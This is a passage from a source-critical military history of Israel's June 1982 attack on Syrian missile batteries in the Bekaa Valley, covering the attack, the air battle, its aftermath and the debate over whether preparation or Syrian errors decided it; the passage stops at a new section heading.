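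Jamming does not switch a radar off, so anti-radiation missiles could still home on it. A crew whose screen is full of noise may even keep transmitting to try to find its target again.

Israel still had to find out which batteries had survived. The camera drones had an advantage here because noise on a radar's frequency does not spoil a television picture. Clary writes that the commander used both the drones' pictures and the 707's receivers to decide which sites still worked. If so, the jammers must have paused or left some frequencies clear for the receivers, but no account describes how.

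### Against the radars, then against the rest

Artillery and aircraft attacked the batteries while the jammers were working. Guns and ground-launched Ze'ev missiles fired on the sites within their range, and spotters used pictures from the Mastiffs to correct the aim. The Ze'evs carried cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over an area. Clary treats the shelling mainly as harassment of the crews. The shelling would have been most dangerous to men reloading, who had to move missiles from trucks to launchers in the open.

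Phantoms then fired anti-radiation missiles. Clarke and colleagues write that one squadron came in fast and low behind the hills while decoys and jamming occupied the Syrian radars. According to Time's *Lebanon Invasion*, published that June, pilots could fire the American-made Shrike missile from as far as 25 miles (40 kilometres). Clary adds a second American type, the Standard. Weapons and Warfare gives 24 Phantoms with two missiles each, or 48 missiles for 19 batteries. Its numbers need some support from elsewhere because it also wrongly claims that the missiles found their targets by heat, but 24 is a believable size for the single squadron that Clarke and colleagues describe.

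A larger force followed to destroy what was left. Clarke and colleagues put it at 60 to 80 Phantoms, Skyhawks and Israeli-built Kfir fighter-bombers. With the first 24, that makes 84 to 104 aircraft, which agrees with Time's "more than 90" and the hundred or so that Ivry had set aside the day before. Clary includes F-16s in this last phase and says the aircraft came in low through gaps in the defences and attacked from several directions at once. He also says E-2C radar aircraft guided them, but his sources may overrate the E-2C, which Israel deliberately publicised as a cover story.

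Accounts differ on which weapon did most of the damage. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Phantoms destroyed the batteries with anti-radiation missiles. The Israeli officers whom Finkel interviewed said their method relied mainly on camera-guided glide bombs aimed at the radar vehicle. Time speculated that laser-guided bombs had also hit some sites. Ivry denied this for the attack itself, telling the magazine that laser-guided bombs were too slow, though aircraft could use them safely later to finish off a site whose defences were gone. His denial does not conflict with the Israeli accounts of glide bombs, because a laser-guided bomb needs somebody to keep a beam on the target until it lands and the glide bomb did not.

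The two weapons probably complemented each other. Anti-radiation missiles worked against crews that kept transmitting. When a crew shut its radar down, the missiles had no signal to follow, but a glide bomb could still hit the vehicle because the navigator steered it by sight. The people who had planned the attack talked about the bombs. American writers may have stressed the anti-radiation missiles because these were American products that the trade press knew well.

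Some Syrian crews kept launching missiles after losing their radars, with little chance of hitting a manoeuvring aircraft. Some lit smoke to protect their sites from laser-guided weapons. Israel was not using such weapons against the sites, but thick smoke would also have hidden them from a bomb's camera. Clary writes that the crews lit the smoke too late, so it marked the sites instead of hiding them.

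Finally, the crews whose radars still worked switched them off. Clary calls this "the ultimate act of futility". That seems unfair, because the crews had just seen what happened to radars that transmitted, and Clarke and colleagues report that some radars did survive the first wave. But a silent battery could not protect anyone else in the valley, which was enough for the attackers while it stayed silent.

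How long the attack took depends on what one counts. Clary's ten minutes may describe only the first strikes on the radars. Weapons and Warfare describes three waves of attack in 45 minutes, and Ivry did not call off the operation until about two hours after it started. Syrian commanders had grounded their fighters at 14:00 so that the missile batteries could fire freely. About 20 minutes later they sent the fighters back up to protect the batteries, so they must have known by then that the batteries were losing.

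### The air battle

The Syrian fighter pilots had little preparation for the situation they flew into. They depended on ground controllers, who watched the radar and told them by radio where to fly. Israel had destroyed the radars in Lebanon, and the radars in Syria could not follow the fighters when they flew low to look for the aircraft attacking the batteries. Israeli jammers also disrupted the radio link. Ivry writes in *Airpower in 20th Century* that formations came in "blindly" along the same route, three to five minutes apart, so he could choose where to ambush them.

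The Israelis had a much better picture. Clary writes that drones circling over Syrian airfields sent back television pictures of fighters taking off. According to Clarke and colleagues, Israeli intelligence staff also listened to the airfields' control towers and the fighters' own radio frequencies. As with the radars, jamming those frequencies would have drowned out what the Israelis wanted to hear. Clarke and colleagues describe jamming and deception as tools for the few moments when a Syrian fighter became a threat, while Clary describes a more general effort to cut the pilots off from their controllers. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the jamming "selective", which fits Ivry's remarks about timing better than Clary's account does.

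Ivry seems to have worried more about his own pilots shooting one another than about the Syrians. Strike aircraft, helicopters, drones and fighters from both sides shared a small space. He therefore sent in one formation of four fighters at a time while the others waited, and called each formation out after a minute or two of fighting. He told the magazine that he did not mind missing some Syrian aircraft if that was safer. His controllers wanted to move faster, and he had to stop them from directing attacks on unidentified aircraft.

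Clarke and colleagues report that formal rules required Israeli pilots to identify an enemy by eye before firing and barred them from crossing into Syria, even in pursuit. The identification rule reduced the advantage of their long-range missiles, but this did not matter much because the Syrian pilots often did not know that anyone was near. According to Clary, the Syrians' warning devices detected radar-guided attacks only from the front or behind, so the Israelis approached from the side. He quotes a witness on the ground who watched a group of Syrian fighters fly figures of eight, apparently with no idea what to do next.

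The Israelis also had a new heat-seeking missile, the AIM-9L, that could hit an aircraft from any direction. Clarke and colleagues found that pilots fired many of their early shots from behind, where an older missile would have worked as well, and that the air force then gave its senior pilots the older and cheaper models. Better missiles helped, but Israeli pilots were often in a winning position before they fired because they had good information and guidance.

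Ivry counts 26 Syrian aircraft shot down in 40 minutes, with no Israeli losses. Clary gives 23 and *Weapons and Warfare* 27. Much larger figures, such as Clary's total of 85, include the days that followed. Ivry also wanted prisoners to exchange in case Syria captured Israeli crews, so he drew some of the fights over Israeli ground troops, who captured nine Syrian airmen.

He thought the Syrian command was panicking. The repeated use of one route supports this view, but he was judging from the other side's headquarters, and no Syrian account is available to test it. Syrian commanders may have known the odds and accepted losses to relieve the batteries. If so, they failed, and the attack on the missiles continued during the air battle. Ivry followed its progress through intelligence reports and briefings from the cell.

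Twenty years later, he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that losing no aircraft had been "mainly luck" because the sky was so crowded.

### Ivry stops the attack

The danger of a collision or a mistaken shot helps explain how the operation ended. Before 16:00, Sella came up from the cell and whispered to Ivry that 13 batteries were destroyed, each with the two confirmations the plan required. The other six were paralysed, with one confirmation each. Intelligence staff detected no radar signals from anywhere in the Syrian formation. Armed aircraft were still circling, ready to attack again.

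As Ivry tells it in *Airpower in 20th Century*, he understood before Sella had finished that there was no point in risking more aircraft. He immediately ordered a stop without consulting Eitan, the chief of staff, who was sitting next to him. He writes that every second might have mattered to some aircraft, and that he sensed Israelis were close to mistakenly shooting down other Israelis.

When he stopped the attack, six batteries still lacked the two confirmations he required to count them as destroyed. Their radars were silent, but the crews could have switched them off. This uncertainty is one reason why published totals for the day range from 14 batteries to all 19. Even so, a battery had to transmit before it could fire with any accuracy, and Israeli receivers would then have detected it. The six were therefore not much of a threat for the rest of that afternoon, and bombing them again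 would have achieved little compared with the risk of an accident.

Weapons and Warfare quotes Sella telling the story a little differently. He says he decided to stop and asked Ivry to authorise it. Israel had destroyed fourteen batteries without losing an aircraft, and Sella expected the Syrians to bring in more batteries the next day in any case. He also remembers that only an hour of daylight was left. That cannot be right if the time was 16:00, because in June the sun sets over Lebanon at about a quarter to seven. But Sella and Ivry agree that they stopped because they thought they had little more to gain that day.

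According to Weapons and Warfare, Sharon harshly criticised Ivry's decision, and Ivry heard complaints through the first evening, though he writes that every level of command later supported him. He sent the aircraft that still had bombs to help the ground forces on other fronts. Some crews found no targets there and had to drop their bombs into the sea, because landing with a full load is dangerous.

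## What Israel won and how long it lasted

When Ivry stopped the attack on the afternoon of 9 June, Sella already expected Syria to bring more missile batteries into the valley the next day. If those batteries had been effective, nine years of preparation would have given Israel one afternoon of safe flying. The extent of Israel's success therefore depends on what happened in the following weeks and years, as well as on what its aircraft had destroyed by 16:00.

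### What counts as a win

A side wins a round if its new measure achieves its purpose before the other side has an answer that would make the measure mostly fail the next time. The win is decisive only if the loser cannot recover in time to affect the campaign.

In the Bekaa, Syria lost the ability to make flights over eastern Lebanon dangerous enough that Israel had to limit them. New radars and launchers alone would not restore that ability, because Israel might destroy them as easily as it had the old ones.

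Israel's win over the Syrian air defences could be decisive for the fighting with Syria without being decisive for the war, and it is hard to say which should count. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates the ceasefire between Israel and Syria to noon on Friday 11 June, 46 hours after the attack began. The siege of Beirut continued until the PLO left the city at the end of the summer, and Israel's attempt to decide who governed Lebanon went on for much longer.

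Four things help to judge the outcome: the losses on each side, Israel's freedom to fly afterwards, the time Syria needed to recover, and the effect on the war. Losses are the best documented, but they matter least in judging whether the win was decisive, because an ally can replace lost equipment.

### Batteries and aircraft destroyed

Published totals disagree partly because they cover different periods. Two later accounts add their own figures. One is a history of the Lebanon crisis that Cox, a former US Navy intelligence officer, wrote for the Navy's history office. The other is Seale's *How U.S. plane helped Israel win a war*, which in May 1984 reported an anonymous American military source's version of the air battle.

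| Source | Batteries destroyed | Syrian aircraft shot down on 9 June | Syrian aircraft shot down over several days |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Airpower in 20th Century* | 13, with 6 more silenced | 26 | not given |
| Clary | 17 of 19 | 23 | 85 |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine | 19 of 19 | about 26 | 82 in the text, 87 in a heading |
| Cox | 29 of 30, over two days | not given | 82 to 86 |
| Seale | not given | more than 80 | 108, from 7 to 9 June |

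The three lowest battery counts may well refer to the same afternoon. Ivry also counts the six silent batteries as "in fact destroyed", which gives 19. If two of the six had only switched off their radars and survived, the total would be Clary's 17. This is a guess, because Clary does not list the sites.

The total of 29 out of 30 batteries covers both 9 and 10 June, according to Cox's longer history, which accompanies Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 080* (2024). *H-Gram 080* itself presents the total as the result of a single Israeli strike in the Bekaa. Cox does not break the total down, but the Israeli target list for 9 June had 19 batteries, which implies about 11 more. Syria had moved five batteries into the valley earlier that week, so it probably brought some of the 11 in overnight, as Sella expected, and lost them within hours. Others may have stood just across the border,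 where, according to the magazine, Syria kept batteries to protect those in the valley.

Syria lost about 26 aircraft on 9 June and 82 in total by the ceasefire. Roughly two thirds of the losses therefore came on other days, most of them probably after the missile batteries were gone. Without the missiles, fighters were the only protection Syria could send to its troops. Seale reports that Assad, a former pilot, was extremely reluctant to commit his air force but thought it politically necessary, and that some pilots wrote farewell letters before taking off.

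Seale's figure of more than 80 for 9 June is probably the total for the whole campaign assigned to one day. His American source also said that a US radar aircraft had helped direct the Israeli fighters, which neither Ivry nor Clary mentions. But Seale also quotes a "senior Syrian source", who said that "we lost over 80 pilots" and called it a massacre. Taken literally, this would mean that hardly any pilot whose aircraft was hit returned, which is unlikely, since many must have come down over ground that Syria held. He may have meant aircraft. Either way, a Syrian admission on this scale makes it hard to dismiss the Israeli total as propaganda. According to Cox, Soviet military journals claimed that Israel lost 67 aircraft, but he puts the real damage at two F-15s hit and none lost.

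The claim of no Israeli losses also applies only to the missile attack of 9 June and air combat during the campaign, not to every flight over Lebanon. Clary writes that Israeli fighter pilots flew more than 1,200 combat sorties and lost one or two aircraft to causes such as poor maintenance and pilot error. At the start of the 1973 war, the air force lost 50 aircraft in a similar number of sorties. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to the 1982 campaign, because many of its sorties were air patrols rather than attacks on defended targets, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

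Ivry attributed the absence of losses on 9 June mainly to luck, and a rough calculation shows how much luck could have contributed. Suppose that 100 aircraft took part in the attack and each had the same independent chance of being lost. At the 1973 loss rate of four per cent, the chance of all 100 returning would be less than one in fifty. At one per cent, it would be more than one in three. The result is therefore good evidence that the attack was much safer than flying in 1973, but it does little to show that the attack was almost free of risk. Israel might have lost an aircraft or two in another attack that was just as well prepared.

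### Freedom to fly

Ivry writes in *Airpower in 20th Century* that by 1982 the Syrian missiles had "narrowed somewhat" Israel's freedom of action in the air over eastern Lebanon. Israel had kept flying there, at some risk. The batteries would have mattered much more once Israeli troops were fighting within their range and needed aircraft overhead at all hours.

After 9 June the air force used methods that would have been reckless within range of working missile batteries. It sent attack helicopters with anti-tank missiles against Syrian armour, and Phantoms and Skyhawks dropped laser-guided bombs on tanks at night. Ivry told Air & Space Forces Magazine that one night operation was meant to stop an armoured division coming from the north. Cox writes that Israel destroyed most of a Syrian armoured brigade on 9 and 10 June. By this measure the win was large and immediate, while the ground battle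 was still going on.

The freedom lasted about two weeks before Syria seriously challenged it. According to the magazine, Syria then moved new missiles into Lebanon, and an Israeli Phantom circling in the area was shot down in what looked like an ambush. Ivry said the missile had come from inside Syria. He ordered an immediate strike and believed it hit three of the four batteries.

This was different from the fight on 9 June. "In some ways it was much more a kind of hunting," Ivry said. The Syrian crews, who had earlier stayed in the same place for a year, now drove into villages to hide, while drones followed them and Israeli pilots waited for them to come out into less populated country. Moving did not save most of the batteries, but it forced Israel to chase them one at a time and gave the crews a chance to shoot first.

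The ambush also showed that Israel had removed the missile threat only inside Lebanon. Missiles in Syria could still reach across the border, and Israel had good reason to leave those alone because it wanted to avoid a general war. Syria had started working on a response within six weeks of its defeat. By late July, American imagery analysts were studying what they took to be Syrian tactics against anti-radiation missiles at a site on the border.

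That answer was not yet good enough to keep the Israelis away. Israel bombed Beirut through the summer of 1982 and was still attacking targets in Lebanon in December 1983, as JTA's *U.S., Israel in Separate Air Strikes over Lebanon* reported.

### New aircraft and Soviet crews

The Soviet Union did little for Syria while the fighting lasted. According to Phillips (1983), in *As Israel and the Arabs Battle, Moscow Collects the Dividends*, Moscow publicly called on 14 June for an end to hostilities, put two airborne divisions on alert and sent five more ships to the Mediterranean, but made no open threat. Phillips was writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute that wanted Washington to take the Soviet threat seriously, but his account of Soviet restraint does little to support that aim.

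Soviet deliveries began once Israel and Syria had reached an uneasy truce. By May 1983, Phillips reports, they were worth about $1.5 billion. Syria received at least 100 modern aircraft, more than it had lost, along with new radars and communications equipment. In the CIA memorandum of May 1984, which draws on information up to 19 April, American intelligence agencies reported that Syria had replacements for every aircraft lost in Lebanon, at least two squadrons of a newer MiG-23, and an automated command system, Vektor 2, to tie its air defences together.

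Israel's air force commander, Amos Lapidot, said much the same a year later. In an interview reported in The Press' *Syrian rockets 'easy targets'* (1985), he said that Syria had replaced all its aircraft losses and had more surface-to-air missiles of every kind. The American memorandum dates the recovery to 1984 or earlier. Syria needed between one and two years to recover in equipment.

The American agencies expected Syria to need years to train enough pilots, and they found that Syrian pilots were still practising the rigid tactics that had failed in June 1982.

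The most conspicuous Soviet delivery was the SA-5, a very large missile designed in the early 1960s to protect Soviet cities from high-flying bombers. Phillips gives its range as about 150 miles (240 kilometres). By the spring of 1983 there were two SA-5 bases, near Damascus and Homs, each with at least 20 missiles. Soviet crews of 600 to 800 men operated them, Soviet airborne troops guarded them, and batteries of shorter-range missiles surrounded them. From these bases the SA-5s could reach aircraft over Lebanon and northern Israel.

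Phillips thought low-flying fighter-bombers had little to fear from the SA-5. It threatened large aircraft that could not turn sharply, including radar and electronic-warfare aircraft. With SA-5s in range, the Boeing 707 that Israel used on 9 June would have had to jam from farther away, and so more weakly, or wait until other aircraft had attacked the SA-5s. The new missile therefore threatened a part of the Israeli method that the SA-6 batteries had not.

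The Soviet crews may have protected the bases better than the missiles did, because an Israeli attack would have killed Soviet soldiers. According to Seale's American source, Syria also obtained Moscow's first promise of direct Soviet support if Israel attacked Syria itself. Phillips puts the Soviet presence at 4,500 to 5,000 troops and technicians, and Seale puts it at about 6,000 technicians. The American agencies thought the SA-5s had only marginal value for Syria's armed forces, and that Moscow had sent them chiefly to repair its relations with Damascus. They may have been right about the missile as a weapon, but a battery that seldom hit anything would still be useful to Syria if Israel was unwilling to bomb it.

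It is uncertain whether any of this was an effective answer, because Israel did not attack the rebuilt network on a comparable scale in the following years. The American memorandum reports few signs that Syria had adopted new tactics, and it predicts that Israel's military lead would probably widen over the next five years. Lapidot called the Syrian batteries an "easy target" because crews had not dug them in or fortified them enough.

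He was speaking to a defence ministry magazine in an issue produced for the Paris Air Show, where Israel had weapons to sell, so he had reason to sound confident. But in the same interview he conceded that long-range missiles could severely limit his air force in a war, which he would have left out if he had only wanted to boast. The concession suggests that by 1985 Syria had regained part of what it lost in 1982, perhaps without being able to protect the batteries themselves any better. A Syrian SA-5 shot down an Israeli F-16 in February 2018, but by then both sides had changed so much that the incident belongs to a different contest.

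### The American strike of December 1983

Eighteen months after the Bekaa attack, Syrian defences shot down two American aircraft over Lebanon, but the details suggest that the losses had causes other than a Syrian recovery.

The United States had sent marines to Lebanon as part of a multinational force, and navy jets photographed Syrian positions. On 3 December 1983, according to a U.S. government letter to the United Nations, Syrian gunners fired some 500 rounds and at least ten SA-7 missiles at two of these jets. The next morning 28 A-6 and A-7 attack aircraft from two carriers bombed Syrian positions east of Beirut. The navy lost one aircraft of each type. The A-7's pilot was rescued, but the A-6's pilot died and the Syrians captured its other crew member.

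The Naval History and Heritage Command attributes both losses to shoulder-fired missiles. A naval chronology on the website HistoryCentral mentions only "antiaircraft fire", which could mean missiles or guns. American officials said at the time that the Syrians had fired radar-guided guns and about 40 heat-seeking missiles, some from the shoulder and some from vehicles. The officials did not know which weapon had hit either aircraft. Shoulder-fired missiles are the most likely cause. None of these sources attributes either loss to the SA-6 or any other radar-guided missile.

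The difference matters because an SA-7 has no radar. A soldier aims it by eye, and it homes on the heat of an aircraft's engine. It emits no signal for a drone to record, a jammer to disrupt or an anti-radiation missile to follow, so most of what Israel had used in the Bekaa would have been useless against it. The strike therefore shows that an air force can defeat radar-guided missiles and still lose aircraft to shoulder-fired ones, at least if it flies low enough for them to reach it. It is not evidence that Syria had rebuilt the capability it lost in 1982.

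The Americans lost two of their 28 aircraft, or about seven per cent. That is a higher rate than Israel's in the first days of the 1973 war, though two losses are too few to establish a rate. The Americans caused much of the trouble themselves. Someone above the commander on the scene, Rear Admiral Jerry Tuttle, ordered an earlier launch over his objection. The Naval History and Heritage Command says that who gave the order is still unknown. Most aircraft took off with the wrong bombs or only part of their bomb load, and their crews had too little time for briefings. Shadow and mist covered the targets at that early hour, and the Americans had no time to carry out a deception plan. Tuttle also did not think the three targets were worth attacking.

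Many of the navy men involved compared the raid unfavourably with the Bekaa attack. The comparison was fair as a comment on planning, but the two forces faced different weapons. The raid is better evidence of haste than of Syria's recovery.

### Missiles aimed at the ground

Syria also looked for a way to threaten Israel without winning the air battle. Ivry told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Syrian defence minister had concluded that Israel won in 1982 through air power and electronic warfare, so the next war would be "surface-to-surface", with missiles fired from the ground at ground targets.

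A ballistic missile has great advantages for a country in Syria's position. Its crew does not need to find an aircraft, hold a radar beam on it or tell it apart from a decoy. The target is usually fixed, such as an air base or a city, so the crew can work out the aim beforehand. The launcher can stay hidden and silent until it fires. Israel could still hunt launchers with drones, as it had hunted the batteries hidden in villages, but jamming and decoys would not help, and destroying a launcher after it fired would be too late to stop the missile. Israel also had no weapon in the 1980s that could reliably shoot such a missile down.

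The Soviet Union supplied the short-range SS-21, and according to the CIA memorandum, Syria had at least nine launchers by spring 1984. Like the SA-5, the SS-21 had never before gone to a country outside the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance.

Ivry goes further and says that this was when Syria and Iraq "started to buy the Scuds", a longer-range Soviet missile, but the defeat in the Bekaa probably strengthened an existing interest rather than creating it. Phillips notes reports that the Soviet Union had delivered Scuds to Egypt in 1973, which would make the idea of answering Israeli air power with missiles at least nine years old by 1982. Iraq also had its own reasons to want Scuds, having been at war with Iran since 1980.

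Surface-to-surface missiles made Israel's control of the air less valuable, because if Syria could hit Israeli air bases from the ground, Israel might dominate the sky and still suffer the kind of damage that air superiority is supposed to prevent. Syria still could not protect a tank column from bombers or keep reconnaissance aircraft out of Lebanon. Nine launchers could not do much damage to Israel either, and the American agencies thought these missiles, too, had marginal military value. Even so, a side that cannot counter a new measure may do better to spend its money on weapons the measure does not work against.

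### The war in Lebanon

Israel's victory in the air let its aircraft support the army's advance through eastern Lebanon and removed a threat to those attacking the PLO farther west. By the end of the summer, Israel had forced the PLO out of Beirut. Israeli troops were surrounding the city and the PLO had no comparable army, so the air force should not get the credit for this. But the siege would have been more dangerous for Israeli pilots if the batteries had survived.

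Israel quickly lost international support as its jets pounded Beirut, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. The missiles in the Bekaa had not directly protected the people of Beirut, but their destruction removed one limit on how Israel fought the war, and Israel's leaders did not use the extra freedom wisely.

Diplomacy cut the contest with Syria short. Seale writes that Assad accepted an American proposal for a ceasefire on condition that Israel withdraw from Lebanon at once. Israel learned of the condition, announced its own ceasefire and moved on Beirut. Sharon later accused the United States of having stopped Israel from "finishing the job" against Syria. If he was right, Israel had little time to use its control of the air before the United States stopped it. But continuing to fight would have risked the general war with Syria that Ivry had been trying to avoid.

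The CIA memorandum lists three Israeli objectives at the start of the invasion: to protect northern Israel from rockets and artillery, to destroy the PLO's organisation in Lebanon, and to install a Lebanese government that would make peace. During the war, Israel added a fourth, to drive out the Syrians if possible. Israel made progress against the PLO but failed to get the government it wanted, and Syrian troops stayed in Lebanon.

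Syria soon recovered politically as well. In January 1984, the CIA's *Implications of the Military Balance of Power in Lebanon* (1984) reported "no weakening of basic Syrian goals in Lebanon". Syria seemed to be hardening its position against the Israeli-Lebanese agreement of 17 May 1983, and it expected the multinational force to leave. By spring 1984, the Lebanese government that Israel had hoped to work with was falling apart. The defeat in the air did not remove the sources of Syria's influence, including its troops on the ground, its ties to Lebanese militias and its willingness to stay longer than anyone else. In August 1989, Hannah's *It's Moscow's Weapons Fighting Lebanon's War, So Moscow Must Step In* (1989) described Syrian troops bombarding Beirut with Soviet arms.

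In Israel, the war divided the public. According to the American memorandum, for the first time a significant number of reservists refused to serve, and large crowds demonstrated against the war while it was still going on. The memorandum found few major military lessons in the war. It suggested that the major lesson for Israeli leaders might be national unity, which they would have to secure before using force again. The air force's success in the Bekaa had not settled what the army was meant to achieve in Lebanon.

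### Ivry's claim of deterrence

Ivry sees a longer benefit, writing in *Airpower in 20th Century* that Israel did not have to fight "a real major war" from 1982 to 2010, partly because of deterrence from the Bekaa attack. He is replying to a former commander who worried that Israel had shown too much of its equipment in a limited war, so his argument depends on the benefit being large.

Ivry's claim has some support. Syria did not try to regain the sky over Lebanon in a second large air battle, and the conclusion that Ivry attributes to its defence minister suggests that the defeat was one reason. But the phrase "a real major war" favours his case because it leaves out Israel's long occupation of southern Lebanon, which lasted until 2000, and its 2006 war with Hezbollah. Israel's enemies in those conflicts had few or no radar-guided batteries to lose, so showing that it could destroy such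 batteries would have done little to deter them.

Other causes also explain why no war between states followed. Egypt, Israel's strongest opponent in 1973, had made peace in 1979, and Syria had little hope of winning without it. Syria had kept the peace on the Golan Heights for eight years before the Bekaa attack. Ivry had judged beforehand that Assad did not want a general war, so it is hard to credit the attack with deterring one.

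Deterrence also worked against Israel. Phillips argued in 1983 that the SA-5s weakened Israel's ability to deter Syria and would encourage Assad to take greater risks in Lebanon. He may have exaggerated, but Israel's victory had helped to bring Soviet crews to Syria, and Israel now had to consider Soviet casualties before it attacked Syrian territory.

Ivry also reports that in 1992 a senior Czechoslovak officer, who had been studying in Moscow at the time of the attack, told him that it had shocked the Soviet military and helped cause glasnost, the Soviet policy of openness in the later 1980s. Ivry says he cannot assess this claim. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates the meeting to 1991 and reports that the officer linked the attack to the collapse of the Soviet Union. Both versions rest on a single conversation about ten years after the attack, which is weak evidence.

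The magazine makes the smaller, more plausible claim that the victory helped the air force regain the standing within Israel's military that it had lost in 1973. This benefited the air force, but not necessarily Israel.

### How long the win was decisive

Israel won decisively if the campaign means its fighting with Syria that ended on 11 June. Syria sent in fighters, and probably more batteries, but neither restored its defences before the ceasefire. The win also looks decisive, though less certainly, if the campaign lasted until the PLO left Beirut. The ambush of the Phantom showed that Syria could make flying dangerous again in places, but not that it could keep Israeli aircraft away from the siege.

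Israel's victory looks less complete from the spring of 1983, when SA-5s with Soviet crews gave Syria a new way to restrict Israeli flights over Lebanon, less than a year after the attack. Israel's original method might still have worked against the SA-6s, and Lapidot evidently thought so in 1985. But Israel could no longer use it without planning for a longer-range missile and a possible clash with the Soviet Union. Syria had found at least a partial answer, though it did so by becoming politically dependent on the Soviets rather than by improving its own crews.

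The win did not decide the wider struggle over Lebanon. Syria kept its army in the country and outlasted Israel's plans for a friendly government there, though it never showed that it could defend a missile battery against the Israeli Air Force.

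## Whether preparation or Syrian mistakes decided the outcome

Israel had prepared for nine years, but mistakes by the Syrian crews also made its task easier. Ivry and his officers credit the preparation, while many foreign analysts put more weight on the mistakes. Both views can be right, because the victory may have required both causes. The disagreement is about what would have happened if one of them had been missing.

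The argument for preparation has three premises:

1. Israel knew where the batteries were and how their crews used the radars because it had worked for more than a year to find out.
2. The planned method turned this knowledge into destroyed batteries, and good fortune on the day added little.
3. Without the preparation, the same air force would have failed or lost many aircraft.

If all three hold, preparation decided the outcome. Each one faces a serious objection.

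### Did Syria give the knowledge away?

Clary writes that the Israeli plan relied on two Syrian mistakes. Syrian crews dug in the SA-6, a mobile missile, and kept it in place for over a year, which helped Israel find the batteries. They also switched on their radars often, and in practice engagements they used more of them than they needed.

In the US Air Force's *Airpower Journal* in 1989, Matthew Hurley wrote that the Soviet equipment was quite good but that the Syrian handling of it was "appalling". He quotes Leonard Perroots, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, who insisted he was serious when he said that the Syrians put their radars in the valley instead of on the hills "because they didn't want to dig latrines".

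A radar in a valley detects only what rises above the surrounding ridges. If a ridge 10 kilometres away stands 1,000 metres above the radar, the lowest line of sight climbs 100 metres per kilometre, so an aircraft 30 kilometres away can hide by flying less than 3,000 metres above the radar. Syria had at least one radar on high ground, on the Baruk ridge west of the valley, but Israeli aircraft attacked it early on.

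Better methods were already available to the Syrians. Hurley cites a 1981 article in *Soviet Military Review* that recommended spare firing positions, ambushes, frequent moves for mobile missiles and dummy sites. In the Bekaa, Syria ignored some of the most useful parts of Soviet doctrine, although Western critics usually accused it of following that doctrine too rigidly. Dummy sites would have been an especially cheap way to counter a year of Israeli photography. Each convincing dummy could have drawn two Phantoms and their four million dollars' worth of guided bombs.

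The Syrians had reasons for some of this behaviour. Assad probably wanted people to see the missiles, and crews cannot learn to use a radar without switching it on. Clary adds that the Syrians remembered what the SA-6 had done in 1973 and concluded that Israel would find an attack too risky. Crews who believed this would have seen little point in moving every few nights. A more lasting reason, given in the CIA memorandum of 1984, is that Syrian officers owed their posts more to religion, family connections and political reliability than to professional skill.

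Those who credit preparation reply that it consisted largely of finding these habits and building the plan on them. A crew's carelessness with its radar helps only an enemy who records the signals and has a jammer or missile that can use them. If the crews had behaved differently, Israel would probably have noticed and planned for that instead. Air & Space Forces Magazine similarly credits real-time intelligence and the "careful exploitation of adversary weaknesses".

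This reply convincingly shows that an unprepared attacker would have gained little from Syria's mistakes, but it does not show that a prepared attacker would have won without them, which is what its defenders want to prove.

The five batteries that arrived just before the attack provide some evidence on whether moving protected a battery. If Israel destroyed 17 of the 19, as Clary believes, at least three of these five were among them. On Ivry's stricter count of 13 confirmed kills, all five could have been among the six unconfirmed ones. The next day Israel reportedly destroyed four more batteries, which Syria had moved in overnight after the network around them had collapsed. Moving once, just before an attack, evidently gave a battery little protection, though frequent moves over many months might have given it much more.

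### Luck and errors on the day

Israel seems to have benefited from some Syrian mistakes on 9 June that no planner could have counted on. Crews fired at decoys without distinguishing them from aircraft and lit their smoke too late. Commanders called their fighters home and then sent them back in small groups along one route. Ivry writes that the Syrian fighters seemed to him to be panicking, which made the battle much easier to control.

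But Israel had provoked several of these errors. It sent the decoys so that crews would waste missiles on them, and it had destroyed or jammed much of what the Syrian pilots relied on for guidance, so even a better controller would have lacked information to pass on. The repeated use of one route is harder to attribute to Israel. Ivry thinks that jamming increased the panic at the Syrian command centre, which is plausible, but the commanders could still have chosen another route. The late smoke was also a Syrian error, though it probably mattered little, because Israel already knew where the sites were.

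Hurley's article contains a broader version of the objection, that Israel won because it was fighting a much weaker force. An unnamed senior Israeli air force officer told an interviewer that the Syrians would have lost even with the best fighter in the world, because of their tactics. Eitan, the chief of staff, complained that he could not judge the MiG-25, a fast Soviet interceptor, from the way the Syrians flew it. He thought nobody could have beaten an Israeli pilot in the same aircraft.

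These remarks count against crediting the victory to American aircraft, but less against crediting it to preparation, since Ivry's definition of preparation includes training. Hurley reports that Israeli ground crews could sometimes refuel and rearm an aircraft in under ten minutes, which takes a lot of practice. Still, a force can be generally well trained without having prepared for a particular attack, and the Israeli fighter pilots would probably have won the air battle even if nobody had studied the missiles.

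The planners' expectations are also evidence, because people who win by luck should be surprised. After an Israeli strike on Libyan-manned missile vehicles in Lebanon in May 1980, Begin announced that the air force could destroy the Syrian batteries in two hours. Ivry publicly denied it. He may have meant the denial, but he would also have wanted to hide such a capability if he had it. At the cabinet meeting on 9 June 1982, Begin asked Amir what losses to expect. Amir said that he could not promise there would be none, but that they would be minimal. The attack took about two hours and Israel lost no aircraft, so the result was only slightly better than the forecast. Luck may explain why Israel lost no aircraft rather than a few, but it probably does not explain why losses were so low.

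### Conditions that favoured Israel

Perhaps any competent air force would have won in the Bekaa. Clary, whose study otherwise admires the operation, ends with reasons not to generalise from it. The fighting was limited in scope, intensity, aims and number of forces. Most of the missiles were SA-6s in fixed and well-known positions. Israel had more aircraft and kept the initiative throughout.

Clarke and colleagues also point to the small size of the theatre, the short supply lines, the political situation and the quality of the enemy. Hurley notes that the Israelis had flown over Lebanon almost unopposed for years, so they knew the ground and the enemy's deployment better than attackers usually do. He suggests that the most important lesson may be to avoid drawing too many lessons from the battle.

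Israel certainly had ample strike aircraft, about a hundred for 19 batteries, so it could send roughly five against each. In a general war it would have faced many more batteries, while its army would have been asking for the same aircraft.

However, Israel had created some of these conditions itself. It knew the positions because it had searched for them, and it had the initiative partly because Ivry had waited a day and chosen the hour. Das (2020), an Indian professor's essay on the battle, says that Israel expanded from 14 combat squadrons to 21, including helicopters, and estimates that this took five to seven years. On a broad definition, that expansion was also preparation. Israel had not created its other advantages, the size of the valley and Assad's wish to avoid a general war. They make the battle a poor guide to other wars, but they do not show that an unprepared force would have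 won it.

### What Syria and the Soviet Union blamed

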